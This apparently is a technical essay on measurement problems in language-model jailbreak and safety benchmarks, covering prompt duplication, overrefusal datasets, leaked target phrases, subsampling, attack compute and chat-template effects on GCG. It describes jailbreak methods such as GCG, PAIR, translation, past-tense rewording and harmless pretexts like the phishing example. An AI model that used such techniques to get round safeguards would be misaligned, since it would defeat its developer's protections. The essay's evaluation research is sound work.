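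Miller's results for Anthropic models on three ordinary capability tests suggest that a correlation of 0.5 is high but possible. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.5. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.3. For RACE-H, another reading test, the implied correlation is only about 0.1. If HarmfulQA's correlation is above 0.28, its average is less precise than one from 313 unrelated prompts, the same number of prompts as in StrongREJECT.

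In a comparison of two models, the relevant correlation is between the differences in their scores, so clustering adds less uncertainty if the same subtopics are hard for both models. The Python library *evalci* (2026), for example, computes clustered standard errors for model evaluations.

### Rigid wording and narrow coverage

HarmfulQA's subtopics provide ready-made clusters, but for other datasets, researchers must first find the near-copies. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) scored the similarity of every pair of prompts in AdvBench. More than 45% of the prompts had a near-identical partner at a threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% had an almost exact copy at 0.99. Any such threshold is arbitrary, so the paper ran the same check on an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. At a threshold of 0.85, nearly 94% of the maths problems were unique, compared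 with only about 11% of the AdvBench prompts. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates than AdvBench, with 16% at that threshold, compared with 3.5% for its maths sample.

Prompts with similar wording aren't always redundant, though. The paired prompts in XSTest are nearly identical, yet a good model should answer one and refuse the other. Prompts are statistically redundant when their scores are correlated, and text similarity is only a rough guide to that.

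Golchin and Wetter also found that phrases such as "without getting caught" recur in AdvBench and HarmBench. They argue that real wrongdoers rarely announce their intentions so openly. That's plausible, but their word counts describe the datasets, not what wrongdoers type. Beyer and colleagues suggest looking at real conversations, for instance by searching WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT chats, for attempts to get harmful information and for harmless requests that the model wrongly refused.

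Templates are the easiest way to make a dataset large. In *SafetyPrompts* (2025), Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that the ones with at least 100,000 entries often came from templates or language models. One of them, HolisticBias, combines 26 sentence templates with around 600 descriptions of people to produce 459,800 test cases. That may be a sensible way to check many descriptions, but it tests them in only 26 kinds of sentence. Of the 59 datasets in the review that were published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their entries from earlier datasets.

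The same review found that 113 of the 144 datasets were in English only. Beyer and colleagues add that most prompts are short and single-turn: the user sends one message and the test ends with the model's reply. They think this narrowness helps explain why crude tricks such as translating a request or putting it in the past tense have worked so well. Covering more languages is difficult because authors need to speak the languages they test, judges are trained mostly on English data, and different models support different languages. Longer conversations are also difficult to test because the user's second message normally depends on the model's first reply, so a fixed script may not suit every model.

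Adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't correct any of this. The confidence intervals in the previous section apply to random draws from a pool, but few benchmarks are built that way. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (*Measuring what Matters*, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks of all kinds and found that only 17.1% used random sampling for even part of their data. They conclude that a smaller, well-designed dataset can support stronger claims than a larger one, at lower cost.

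*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives some evidence that careful prompt selection makes scoring methods agree more closely. The study applied the scoring methods of several benchmarks to the same answers from 13 open models. For prompts from HarmEval, which were selected for offensive wording using a toxicity classifier, the share of answers rated unsafe varied between methods with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. For prompts from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, it was about 11 points. Those prompts were filtered for requests that a written answer can clearly fulfil, which leaves less room for disagreement about whether it did.

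### Harmless prompts with a second use

Overrefusal datasets have the opposite problem, because their prompts have to sound dangerous without being so. Beyer and colleagues compare examples from two of them. XSTest includes a clearly harmless question about how to stab a balloon to make it pop. OR-Bench, a larger dataset written with the help of a language model, includes a request for an email resembling a phishing attempt, supposedly to learn the warning signs. This request is dual-use, since the email would work just as well on a victim, and giving a harmless excuse is a common jailbreaking technique. If a developer's rules forbid writing such emails for any reason, OR-Bench penalises the model for following those rules.

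| Dataset | Harmless prompts | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | hand-picked and unambiguous | small, with repetitive wording |
| OR-Bench (hard subset) | 1,000 | large, and difficult for leading models | many dual-use requests |
| CoCoNot contrast set | 1,306 | large, with prompts similar to XSTest's | not yet used to test defences when Beyer and colleagues wrote |

The size of the OR-Bench subset comes from *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for safety testing. Detecting the XSTest gap between o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would take about 820 prompts, and both of the larger sets exceed that, at least before any allowance for clusters. Beyer and colleagues recommend extending XSTest or adopting the CoCoNot contrast set. Either would take little compute to run, because an overrefusal test needs only one answer per prompt and no attack.

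In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues partly defend OR-Bench. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. OR-Bench's ranking resembled those of other overrefusal benchmarks far more than those of tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, so it isn't just a capability test. But this doesn't answer the dual-use objection, because a model that is too willing to write phishing emails would also do well on OR-Bench.

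Desai and colleagues also found that models that refuse harmful requests more often tend to refuse harmless ones more often. Much of that trade-off is probably real, but dual-use prompts would exaggerate it, since the same cautious refusal can count as correct on one benchmark and wrong on another.

### Defences that have seen the test

A public dataset can leak into a model's training data, and a good score may then reflect familiarity with the test. With safety benchmarks this can happen openly, because researchers often train a defence on the same kind of prompts they later use to evaluate it.

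The datasets leak target phrases as well as prompts. Automated attacks such as GCG need an output to aim for, so the datasets pair each request with a target phrase that might open a compliant answer. Nearly all of these phrases begin with "Sure, here". A defence can therefore score well by learning to avoid that opening, even if the model would still give the harmful answer with a different one.

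R2D2, a defence published with HarmBench that trains a model against GCG, seems to have this weakness. According to Beyer and colleagues, the trained model held up fairly well against other attacks that aim for the dataset's target phrases, but remained vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request and relies much less on those phrases. This result alone doesn't show whether the cause is leaked targets or the more general problem of training against only one attack. Another test by Beyer and colleagues gives weak evidence for leaked targets, since it used only one prompt. They gave several models a harmless request for a blog post about a software library and measured the probability each model assigned to an answer in the "Sure, here" style. Several safety-trained models assigned it an extremely low probability, probably because they had learned to avoid such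 openings.

Leakage may also affect guardrails, which are separate models that screen for dangerous prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guardrails and reported a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts compared with public ones. The paper treats the drop as a possible sign of leakage, but the new prompts could have been harder.

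Beyer and colleagues propose predefined training and test splits with no prompts in common. This takes little effort, but a random split would not be enough for a dataset like AdvBench, because near-copies of the same request would end up in both splits. Each cluster of similar prompts needs to go entirely into one split. Even then, the test would still contain target phrases the defence had seen in training, unless the dataset's creators varied those as well.

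Their second proposal is to release new held-out prompts regularly, perhaps every quarter. *The Scales of Justitia*, a 2025 survey of safety evaluation, gives two more reasons to do this: developers fix the failures old prompts reveal, and attackers invent new methods. Many benchmarks of other abilities are already updated with new questions. *Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that keeps collecting new programming problems from websites, and others that generate questions automatically.

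Safety researchers have begun trying to update benchmarks automatically. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) presents a system of several AI agents that builds safety benchmarks for models that process both images and text. The system can also update existing benchmarks by replacing the worst 20% or 50% of their items. However, a change in score between two editions could come from the model or from the new prompts. To tell which, researchers have to run the older models on the new edition, which means repeating much of the work when the attack takes a lot of compute.

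The third option is to keep the test hidden. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, publishes a leaderboard and a few examples but not its test questions, and acknowledges that this makes its results harder to reproduce. The industry consortium MLCommons also uses hidden prompts for its AILuminate safety benchmark. Outsiders can't check hidden prompts for the duplicates and ambiguous requests described above, so they have to trust the organiser's quality control. If the tested model runs on its developer's servers, the evaluator also has to send the prompts there, where the developer could see them.

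### Whose definition of harm?

AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal in some countries and legal in others. A model that answers them may be following its developer's rules, yet the benchmark counts this as a failure. Beyer and colleagues argue that no universal definition of harm exists, and that research on attacks should measure how hard it is to make a model depart from what its developer intended. Building a separate dataset for every developer would be impractical, so they would keep only requests that most, if not all, developers forbid. They consider StrongREJECT a good example, since its creators combined the published rules of several developers before collecting any prompts. CoCoNot does not meet this standard, because some of its supposedly harmful prompts are acceptable to some developers.

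This makes comparisons between developers fairer, but it also narrows what they cover. If one developer permits something dangerous, the filter removes that topic from the benchmark and no developer's score falls. The filter also favours harms that everyone has already thought of. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 81% of the 210 AI safety benchmarks it reviewed tested only known, predefined risks. Researchers comparing two attacks can accept this restriction, but it's a serious gap for a regulator deciding whether a product is safe.

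Benchmarks based on developers' rules don't necessarily agree either. Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied five benchmarks, including StrongREJECT, that all take their categories of harm from such rules. For each category, they checked whether different benchmarks ranked the 13 models in a similar order. The average correlation between rankings was 0.84 for fraud and 0.85 for adult content, but only 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. Within a single benchmark, the privacy ranking had an average correlation of 0.69 with the rankings for other harms. A model's apparent safety on privacy therefore depended more on the choice of benchmark than on anything specific to privacy. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this analysis exploratory because it covers only 13 models and matches categories by name alone.

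### What does the score measure?

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what a test is supposed to measure. It is separate from precision. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can keep producing the same score while leaving out much of what it should cover. Bean and colleagues found that almost half of the definitions in the benchmarks they reviewed were contested, and they name "harmlessness" as a typical example.

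Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined whether HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. They used results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford University. HELM Safety includes four datasets related to refusal, but only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, had enough variation to analyse. The other three had average pass rates between 92% and 94%.

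Stewart and colleagues extend the ability-and-difficulty models in the NIST report. If refusal is a single trait, one ability per model should be enough to predict which prompts that model will refuse. To test this, they hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. Their predictions were clearly better with three abilities per model (for plain requests, requests with added context and requests for copyrighted text) than with one.

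Ability on copyright prompts correlated at only 0.45 with ability on plain requests, whereas abilities on plain and contextual requests correlated at 0.79. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training. A model that never memorised a song's lyrics can't reproduce them, even if it would comply with the request. Without the copyright prompts, two abilities still predicted better than one, though by a smaller margin. The analysis relied on HELM's judges and a strict pass mark, so HarmBench's own classifier might give different results.

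Of HarmBench's 400 text prompts, 100 ask for copyrighted text. Suppose one model reproduces 60% of the copyrighted texts and gives harmful answers to 10% of the other 300 prompts, while a second model has rates of 30% and 20%. Both fail on 90 prompts, so both have an ASR of 22.5%, although the second is twice as likely to help with a dangerous request. Quadrupling the dataset in the same proportions would halve the error bars, but the two models would still have the same ASR.

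The same doubt applies across benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on different refusal benchmarks often correlated weakly, in some cases around zero or below. Across a group of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, the similarity of two benchmarks' rankings was better predicted by whether both used a language model as judge than by whether both were meant to measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues stress that low correlations don't prove the benchmarks are bad, because refusal may be a family of loosely related behaviours.

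If so, papers should report a separate score for each kind of harm, which makes size matter again. HarmBench has 400 text prompts but only 25 about harassment. By the power formula from the previous section, a test with 25 prompts can reliably distinguish an ASR of 10% only from one of about 42% or more. A benchmark would need to be several times larger than the ones in use to detect smaller differences in every category, and its new prompts would need to be spread across the categories and differ enough from each other to add information.

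## What happens when each paper tests its own subset?

Many papers on attacks and defences don't use all the prompts in a benchmark. Beyer and colleagues list papers that tested on as few as 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts. Researchers usually do this because they lack computing power, want to focus on harder prompts or want to drop poor ones. Beyer and colleagues write that many papers document the selection poorly or not at all.

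### How the subsets came about

The 40 prompts come from *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), in which Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues trained models to resist jailbreaks. They tested on the first 40 prompts of HarmBench's test set because attacks such as GCG take too much compute to run on all of it. The rule is short and public, so anyone with the dataset can find the same prompts. Four of the five people who wrote that paper later co-wrote the critique by Beyer and colleagues, so they are partly criticising their own practice. The critique's GCG demonstrations use the first 100 HarmBench prompts.

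*MixAT* (2025), which proposes another training method, also uses 40 prompts from the HarmBench test set, but it takes the first 40 that don't involve copyright, because small models often can't reproduce protected texts. If any of the first 40 prompts in the set involve copyright, the two papers tested different prompts under the same description, "40 HarmBench prompts". Taking prompts from the top of a file gives a fair sample only if their order is unrelated to their difficulty.

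The figure of 159 comes from work by Hughes and colleagues on sampling many answers to the same request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the same selection and explains that HarmBench's test set has 320 text prompts, of which 159 remain after removing those that involve copyright or come with a passage of context.

One subset has become a small standard. The 2023 PAIR paper selected 50 AdvBench prompts to avoid duplicates and near-duplicates. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) still uses that list to compare eight attacks.

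The complaint about documentation doesn't fit these cases very well, whatever the state of the wider literature, because a careful reader can reconstruct all of these subsets. But the reader can't compare the results, because the papers all name HarmBench yet tested different subsets of 40, 40, 100 and 159 prompts.

### What a different draw does to the score

Suppose that two teams each draw 50 of AdvBench's 520 prompts at random. On average they will share $50 \times 50 / 520$, or about five. Suppose also that both teams test the same copy of the same model with identical settings, and that the model would give harmful answers to half of the 520. Any gap between their scores is then due to the draw alone. With $N$ prompts in the benchmark, $n$ in each subset and a full-set attack success rate (ASR) of $p$, its standard deviation is

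$$\mathrm{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

The last fraction accounts for each team drawing from a finite list without repeats. The result here is 9.5 percentage points. The two teams' scores would differ by seven or eight points on average, and by 20 points or more about one time in twenty. For a model with an ASR of 10%, the gap would be about 12 points or more one time in twenty. If both teams had used the same 50 prompts, they would have got the same score.

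Separate draws also rule out McNemar's paired test, which can reach significance only if there are at least six prompts on which just one of the two models failed. If two teams' subsets share only five prompts, the difference on those prompts can't be significant, even if one model refuses all five and the other answers all five.

Random subsets give the correct ASR on average, but subsets chosen by difficulty generally don't. If a model gives harmful answers to 5% of 400 blatant requests and 50% of 120 borderline ones, its ASR on all 520 is about 15%. A team that keeps only the borderline prompts because they challenge the model will report 50%, and a team that drops them as poor quality will report 5%.

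The distortion is worse if researchers choose hard prompts by whether a competing method failed on them. Suppose that two equally good attacks each succeed on a random half of the prompts, and that a researcher keeps only those on which the older attack failed. The older attack then scores 0% by construction, while the newer one scores about 50% and appears much stronger.

Removing duplicates is easier to defend, since AdvBench's many near-copies add cost but little information. If its 520 prompts fell into groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they would provide about as much information as 95 unrelated ones. Attacking all 520 would then cost about ten times as much as attacking 50 distinct prompts, for less than twice the information. The group size and correlation are assumptions, but they illustrate why a carefully cleaned list of 50 can be a better use of money than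 the full AdvBench.

### The cost of an attack

Beyer and colleagues measure compute in forward passes, or single runs of the model. GCG uses 256,000 per prompt, which is consistent with 500 steps that each try 512 candidate texts. It also needs 500 backward passes, which compute how the output would change with the input. PAIR uses up to 60 answers each from the tested model and the model that rewrites the request. At 500 tokens per answer, that is up to 60,000 forward passes, not counting the judge.

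| Test | Forward passes per prompt | 50 prompts | 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, one 500-token answer | 500 | 25,000 | 260,000 |
| PAIR | up to 60,000 | up to 3 million | up to 31 million |
| GCG | 256,000 | 12.8 million | 133 million |

Sending all of AdvBench to a model without an attack therefore takes about as many passes as running GCG on a single prompt. Limited compute justifies subsampling only when the test involves a compute-intensive attack.

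These counts are rough. A pass in GCG processes a whole prompt, while a pass during ordinary generation usually processes one new token, so GCG's real disadvantage is probably larger than the table shows. However, GCG's default settings vary. Beyer and colleagues describe 250 steps as the default in their experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues also use 250, which would halve GCG's count.

According to *MixAT*, running GCG on the 240 test prompts that don't involve copyright would take six days per model on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At 36 minutes per prompt, 40 prompts would take one day. The paper compares six versions of one mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-14B. Testing all six would take 36 days of computing with 240 prompts and six days with 40. That difference could determine whether a university group with only a few processors can run the experiment.

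Researchers can also save compute by running fewer attack steps on each prompt. Beyer and colleagues show that GCG can reach substantial success rates in far fewer steps than its default. Running 50 steps on each of 520 prompts takes about as much compute as running 500 steps on each of 50. Using more prompts with fewer steps suits a comparison between models, as long as every model is attacked with the same effort. Using fewer prompts with more steps is better for finding out how badly a defence can fail, because a weak attack makes a model look safer than it is.

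### Who pays for a private subset?

Beyer and colleagues reply that subsampling shifts work to later researchers. To compare fairly with a paper that used its own subset, a researcher has to rerun every earlier method on a common set of prompts, and sometimes retrain the defended models. They conclude that inconsistent subsets increase the total resources the field needs.

Suppose each new paper introduces one attack and compares it with all earlier attacks on the same model. If every paper draws its own 50 prompts, the tenth paper has to run ten attacks on 50 prompts each. That is 500 attacked prompts, almost as many as one run on all 520 prompts in AdvBench. Over the first 20 papers, the total is 10,500. If each paper instead ran only its own attack on all of AdvBench and copied the earlier results, the total would be 10,400. Private subsets therefore require more attacked prompts only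 after about 20 papers, and only if researchers rerun every earlier attack. If they don't, they run fewer prompts but can't compare the attacks on the same subset.

With a shared list of 50 prompts, the same 20 papers would have attacked 1,000 prompts in total. The argument about extra work for later papers therefore strongly supports sharing prompts, but gives much weaker support for using the full dataset, which has to be justified by precision. Papers can also copy earlier results only if everything else matches, including the exact model version, the chat template and the judge.

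### What 40 or 50 prompts can show

Beyer and colleagues themselves present the case for small datasets. Attacks on language models need far more computation than attacks on image classifiers did, so requiring larger datasets would exclude poorer groups. Small tests also let researchers try ideas quickly, and large effects, such as the success of Andriushchenko and colleagues' attacks, show up even with 50 prompts.

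*MixAT* tests Qwen2.5-14B on 40 prompts, which is enough to distinguish some training methods but not others. The paper counts a prompt as a failure if any of its attacks succeeds. The model trained with LAT, an existing method, failed on 30 of the 40 prompts, and the one trained with MixAT failed on 6. That gap is statistically significant however the failures overlap. A variant of MixAT that also trains on GCG attacks failed on only 2, which lowers the attack success rate from 15% to 5% but is a difference of only four prompts. Even if the variant fixed four failures and introduced no new ones, the exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.125.

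The same problem affects one of the paper's arguments about its design. On a smaller model, Zephyr-7B, preparing the training attacks in advance instead of generating them during training raised failures from 5 prompts to 10. The lowest possible p-value for that difference is 0.06. A second model showed a larger rise, from 10 to 21, so the conclusion may well be right, but the Zephyr result adds little support for it.

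Perfect scores need the same caution. Xhonneux and colleagues report "up to 100% attack robustness". If an attack fails on all 40 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the true ASR still extends to 8.8%.

*MixAT* acknowledges that its small sample increases the variance, but calls the 40 prompts a good proxy because models and attacks showed mostly the same trends on the full test set. That check left out GCG, so the proxy remains untested for the attack that matters most. GCG was the reason for using a subset, and the paper names it as the main weakness of models trained with MixAT.

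The more general justification is that machine learning has often advanced despite poor measurements. Beyer and colleagues mention evidence that improvements in model design found on one image dataset tend to carry over to others, and that image generators improved quickly although researchers criticised the standard metrics. But the closest precedent for jailbreaks is research on attacks against image classifiers. Most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues examined there failed, and weak tests had hidden this. People can look at an image generator's pictures even when the metric is poor, but a defence that does well on a weak test may offer no protection.

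### Choosing 100 questions out of 14,000

Some subsets are designed to predict the full score. The best-known example is *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024), which estimated models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with about 14,000 questions, from their answers to 100 selected questions. The estimates were off by about two percentage points on average, and by less than four for nearly all models. If the 100 questions were drawn at random and the results simply averaged, the estimate for a model that gets 65% right on the whole test would be off by almost four points on average.

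The method relies on earlier models that have already answered every question. Maia Polo and colleagues used public results for 395 models, three quarters of them to choose the questions and the rest to check the estimates. The simplest version groups together questions that the same models tend to get right or wrong. From each group it takes the most typical question, called an anchor. A group's share of the benchmark becomes its anchor's weight $w_i$, and the estimated score is

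$$\hat S = \sum_{i \in \text{anchors}} w_i\,Y_i$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if the new model answers anchor $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If an anchor stands for 300 questions, one answer counts for all 300.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, makes this more stable. It extends the model of ability and difficulty that NIST recommends by giving each question a discrimination $s_j$, which measures how sharply the question separates able models from weak ones:

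$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = s_j\,(a_i - d_j)$$

The other symbols (chance of success, ability and difficulty) are as before. Maia Polo and colleagues use a version with several abilities. They group questions by these fitted values instead of by the pattern of right and wrong answers. They then estimate the new model's abilities from its 100 answers and use them to predict its chance of success on each question it hasn't answered. Finally, they combine these predictions with the weighted score from the anchors.

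The theory also explains why many prompts contribute so little. The information that question $j$ provides about model $i$ is

$$I_{ij} = s_j^2\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$$

which is largest when the model has an even chance of success. A prompt that the model refuses 99% of the time provides about 25 times less information than one with the same discrimination that it refuses half the time. Adaptive testing uses this directly. After each answer the software updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the most informative remaining question, so different models receive different questions.

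Methods that estimate a full benchmark score from a few questions may benefit less from choosing those questions carefully than from knowing how earlier models' answers relate to their total scores. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with 50 questions per new model. When the new models resembled the earlier ones, the best method from *tinyBenchmarks* reduced the average error by 30% compared with a plain average over random questions. Random questions reduced it by 37% when a regression fitted to the earlier models converted the answers into a full score.

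Then Zhang and colleagues chose the strongest models as the new ones and let the methods learn only from weaker models. Most of the methods no longer beat the plain average. One statistical correction beat it reliably, but only by a modest amount. This seems to conflict with *tinyBenchmarks*, where the estimates stayed accurate on the most recent models. The likely explanation is that recent models aren't necessarily stronger, particularly on a public leaderboard. Maia Polo and colleagues themselves warn of larger errors after rapid gains in ability and recommend updating the chosen questions regularly.

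### Does the selection work for safety prompts?

Two studies from 2026 tried these methods on safety benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) tested adaptive selection on six benchmarks. It measured how well a subset reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of ten held-out models, using a rank correlation that equals 1 if the order is identical. The table shows how many prompts adaptive selection needed to reach a correlation of 0.90, and the correlation reached with the same number of random prompts.

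| Benchmark | Prompts | Needed by adaptive selection | Correlation with as many random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 |

The savings on AIR-Bench are very large, but on HarmBench random prompts did just as well. On SafetyBench, random prompts did much better, reaching 0.90 with about 556 prompts.

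*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used 192 models and eight benchmarks, and looked mainly at the error in the estimated score. With about ten prompts, adaptive selection gave 18% to 34% less error than random selection on HarmBench and two other benchmarks. The advantage faded quickly, and with 50 prompts random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive selection therefore helps most at sizes well below those that jailbreak papers use. A researcher who can run 50 prompts may do about as well with a random draw, provided that everyone uses the same draw.

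A prompt can look informative by luck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 prompts that best separated the models in one half, and checked them on the other. With the standard fitting method, those prompts kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. A correction that pulls extreme values towards the average raised this to 68% and 76%. Spagliardi and colleagues likewise warn that the fitted values describe a particular group of models, not fixed properties of the prompts.

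Both studies chose their held-out models at random from the same pool, which was the easy case in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Neither study therefore shows that the chosen prompts would work for a safer or more capable generation of models, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which selects whole benchmarks instead of prompts, also reports lower accuracy for unfamiliar model families and leaves open how quickly a selection goes out of date. The chosen prompts could also work less well for a newly defended model, since a defence may change which requests get through as well as how many.

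Neither study ran an attack that searches for a new prompt against each model, as GCG and PAIR do. Researchers most need to save money on these tests, but the method suits them poorly because it needs complete results from many earlier models, and a request that is hard to jailbreak with one attack may be easy with another. Spagliardi and colleagues had results from 77 models on HarmBench's 400 text prompts. Collecting the same results under GCG would take almost 8 billion forward passes, about 60 times as many as attacking one model on all of AdvBench.

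A subset can't give a more precise score than the full benchmark. MMLU has enough questions that its full score is a good target for a subset to estimate. HarmBench's full score already has a margin of error of up to about five points either way as an estimate of behaviour on similar requests, and any error from using a subset adds to that. The *tinyBenchmarks* method depended on thousands of questions and hundreds of fully tested models, which Beyer and colleagues leave out when they cite it as a sign that large samples may be unnecessary.

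### A published dev split

Beyer and colleagues propose that each new dataset come with a dev split for trying out ideas and testing the parts of a method, while headline claims would still require the full dataset. This keeps most of the savings from subsampling, and papers that use only the dev split would at least test on the same prompts.

The proposal doesn't set a size for the dev split. With 50 prompts and two independent sets of results, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 27 percentage points when ASR is around 50%. That is enough to discard ideas that don't work, but not to rank two good defences. It would also help if the creators took one prompt from each group of near-copies and covered every category of harm. Researchers who tune a method on the dev split should leave those prompts out of the headline score, or the score will partly reflect the tuning.

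Beyer and colleagues concede that the scheme could increase fragmentation. If reviewers start accepting dev-split results as sufficient, authors will have less reason to do the full run. To counter this, they propose that the software and documentation state which claims each tier can support, and that reviewers insist on full results for the main claims.

HarmBench's history suggests that the risk is real. The benchmark came with 100 prompts reserved for tuning, but Xhonneux and colleagues still based their main results on 40 of the test prompts, and NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, published the paper.

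## How much do chat templates, system prompts and tokenisation change the result?

Two teams can test the same prompts on the same model and still send it different text, because a benchmark supplies only the request and each team's software adds everything around it. Mistakes in that added text are easy to miss because they rarely cause an error message and the model usually still answers fluently.

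### From a question to a token sequence

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) shows how one harmless question, "What percussion instruments are easy to learn?", is formatted for three families of models. For Meta's Llama 3 models, the software begins with a marker for the start of the text, followed by a header that opens the system turn, the system prompt and an end marker. It then adds a header for the user's turn, the question and another end marker. Finally, it adds a header that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

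Google's Gemma 2 has markers for the user and the model but no system turn. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 has a system turn, and its standard template fills it with a line describing the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. A researcher who supplies no system prompt may therefore be testing Qwen with one.

Llama 3.2's chat template inserts the current date, so the same script sends different tokens on different days. *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (2025) shows a copy of the template from 12 February 2025. *AdversariaLLM* warns that the changing date can alter a model's behaviour when somebody repeats an experiment later, but gives no figure for the effect. Using a constant date in the template removes the problem.

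Researchers often get templates from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and publishes the software to run them. *AdversariaLLM* found that some of these templates differ from the developers' own, and that some models come with wrong or missing end-of-turn tokens.

A few chat-template markers can affect the result because safety training uses them too. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity at the header that opens the assistant's turn can be used to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, in models including Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A prompt without that header may therefore lack a cue that normally leads to refusal.

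### One invisible space

Beyer and colleagues measured the effect of a single token. They ran GCG on Llama 2 7B Chat with the first 100 HarmBench prompts, using Meta's template without a system prompt, as recommended for that model. They tested the prompt after every search step and used many-trial scoring, so one harmful answer at any step counted as a success.

Llama 2 begins each answer with a token that stands for a space. The tokeniser doesn't automatically add this token to GCG's target phrase, such as "Sure, here", so the experimenter has to insert it. Omitting it is a mistake that can't be seen in the printed answers, because the space disappears when the software turns the tokens back into text.

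GCG tries to reduce the loss, a measure of how unlikely the model finds the target phrase. For a target of $m$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p\,(t_i \mid \text{prompt},\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Suppose the model gives the space token a 99% chance of coming first. If the target begins with that token, it adds only $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01, to the sum. If the target begins directly with "Sure", that word has at most a 1% chance and adds at least $-\log 0.01$, or about 4.6. The search then has to make the space less likely before it can make much progress on anything else.

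After 250 steps, GCG's attack success rate (ASR) was 91% with the space token and 63% without it. An unpaired z-test with 100 prompts per condition gives a p-value of about 0.000003, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

The mistake makes the model look safer than it is. If a team attacked an undefended model with the correct code and a defended one with the faulty code, a useless defence could appear to cut the ASR by 28 points.

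*AdversariaLLM*, by an overlapping group of researchers, also reports a gain of up to 28 points for GCG on Llama 2, but attributes it to several tokenisation fixes together, so the space token may not account for the whole gap. The two reports may well use the same data, so the second is not an independent replication.

### Small changes to an attack on Llama 3.1

Beyer and colleagues' other experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a later Meta model. They again ran 250 steps of GCG on the first 100 HarmBench prompts with many-trial scoring, but varied details that careful researchers might reasonably set differently. The table compares each variant with their reference set-up, which used Meta's recommended template, a system prompt and a strict filter for invalid token sequences. The p-values come from the same unpaired z-test.

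| Set-up | ASR | Gap from reference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 77% | | |
| Hugging Face's default template | 85% | +8 points | 0.15 |
| Filter from nanoGCG, a common GCG implementation | 78% | +1 point | 0.87 |
| Filter that allows non-ASCII characters | 73% | −4 points | 0.51 |
| No system prompt | 47% | −30 points | 0.00001 |

Leaving out the system prompt was the only change whose effect clearly exceeded chance. Among the five set-ups with a system prompt, ASR ranged from 71%, for a quantised model, to 85%. A chi-squared test of whether all five could share one underlying rate gives a p-value of 0.16. Beyer and colleagues write that ASR "varies significantly" across these set-ups, but this claim falls short of the statistical standard they ask of other papers.

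A paired test might still find a template effect, since both set-ups were tested on the same 100 requests. The attack failed on 15 requests with the Hugging Face template and on 23 with Meta's. The difference would be significant under the exact version of McNemar's test if the attack failed on at least 13 of the same requests with both templates. If failures were unrelated, the expected overlap would be only three or four. The real overlap is probably larger, but GCG picks its candidate texts partly at random, so even two runs of the same set-up would probably not fail on exactly the same requests. The scores for individual prompts would show the actual overlap.

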